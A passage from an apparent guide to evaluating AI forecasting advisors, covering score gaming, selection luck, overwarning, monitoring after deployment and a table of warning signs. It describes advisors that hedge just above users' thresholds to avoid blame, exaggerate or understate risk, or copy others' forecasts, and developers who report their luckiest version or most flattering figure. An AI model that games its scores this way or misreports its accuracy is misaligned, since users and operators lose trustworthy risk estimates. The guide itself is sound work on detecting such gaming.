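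A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 will, on average, worsen that score by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if the forecast exactly matches that probability. If entrants can skip questions, those that avoid the hard ones may get the best scores. The evaluator should require an answer to every question and fill any gap with the baseline forecast.

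Deadlines can have a similar effect. On the platform CSET-Foretell, a top forecaster said that one question would earn many points if it resolved yes, but could only resolve no years later: "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". A company selling an advisor has the same incentive to overstate probabilities if its successes become known quickly and its false alarms take years to confirm. A report should therefore include the number of unresolved forecasts and their average probability.

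If a score compares entrants with each other, someone can look better by entering bad forecasts under fake accounts. Scoring everyone against a fixed baseline that no entrant can influence removes this benefit.

When many systems compete, the best score is partly luck. Suppose 100 systems are equally good, and luck typically moves each one's Brier score by 0.003, independently of the others. The winner will finish about 0.0075 ahead of the average, which is as much as leading language models improved on ForecastBench in six months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who raised this concern about the benchmark's two-weekly rounds: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

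The same thing happens in private when a developer tries 100 versions of a system and publishes the results of the best. The remedy in both cases is to pick the winner on one set of questions and report its score on a new set. The developer should also disclose how many versions it tried.

**Warning of everything.** An advisor that gives every road an 11% chance of flooding every night will never miss a flood. It would also cost the county $20 million in road closures, ten times what the floods would cost if nobody ever closed a road, so the problem would be obvious from the saving row. Overwarning is harder to spot when an advisor writes prose. A monthly briefing that lists 40 things that "could escalate" will usually include whatever happens next. The evaluator should count a risk as a warning only if the advisor gives it a probability and a deadline, and should then count every such risk,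 including those that did not happen.

### Watching the advisor in use

A good test result can go out of date quickly. The developer may replace the underlying language model, a news source may close, or a river may change course. The operator should save every forecast with its time, the version of the system and the evidence the system used. The operator should also record what the user did, because otherwise nobody can tell a false alarm from a warning that prevented the event.

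Feedback on rare-event forecasts comes slowly, so checks that don't depend on outcomes are useful. After each update, the operator can ask the advisor the same 200 questions with the same evidence. If the average forecast probability for rare events falls from 3% to 1%, the operator should find out why before the next storm.

An operator can also add up the advisor's probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. If the forecasts for one month add up to six floods and 12 occur, the advisor may be understating the risk. If the probabilities were accurate and the floods independent, 12 or more would occur in only 2% of such months. But an operator who checks every month would see at least one such month in about one year in five, and more often when a single storm floods several roads. The operator, like the engineer, therefore needs a threshold for acting on these signs.

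A change in miss or false alarm rates doesn't always mean a change in skill. In recent years, US tornado warnings have produced fewer false alarms but missed more storms and given less notice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters were no less skilled but had started to require stronger evidence before they warned.

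| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| False alarms fall while misses rise | Someone raised the warning threshold, and skill may be unchanged |
| Average lead time improves while misses rise | The advisor now misses the events that are hardest to see early |
| Nearly every forecast is close to the base rate | The advisor is making status-quo forecasts |
| Many forecasts are just above the user's threshold | The advisor is hedging to avoid blame for a miss |
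| Forecasts follow the market price or official forecast a day later | The advisor is copying and adds little |
| Results were much better on past events than they are in use | Outcomes leaked into the test, or the developer published the luckiest version |
| Forecasts change when there is no news | The developer updated the model, or the answers depend on small changes in wording |
| Events happen much more often than the forecasts imply | The advisor understates the risk, or one cause produced many events |
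| Users act on every warning and the event never follows | The warnings work, or the advisor exaggerates, and only cases where nobody acted can show which |
| Users stop acting on warnings | They have lost trust, or the warning threshold does not match their costs |
| Unresolved or canceled questions pile up | Failures may be missing from the results |
| The headline figure differs from one report to the next | The developer is choosing the most flattering row |
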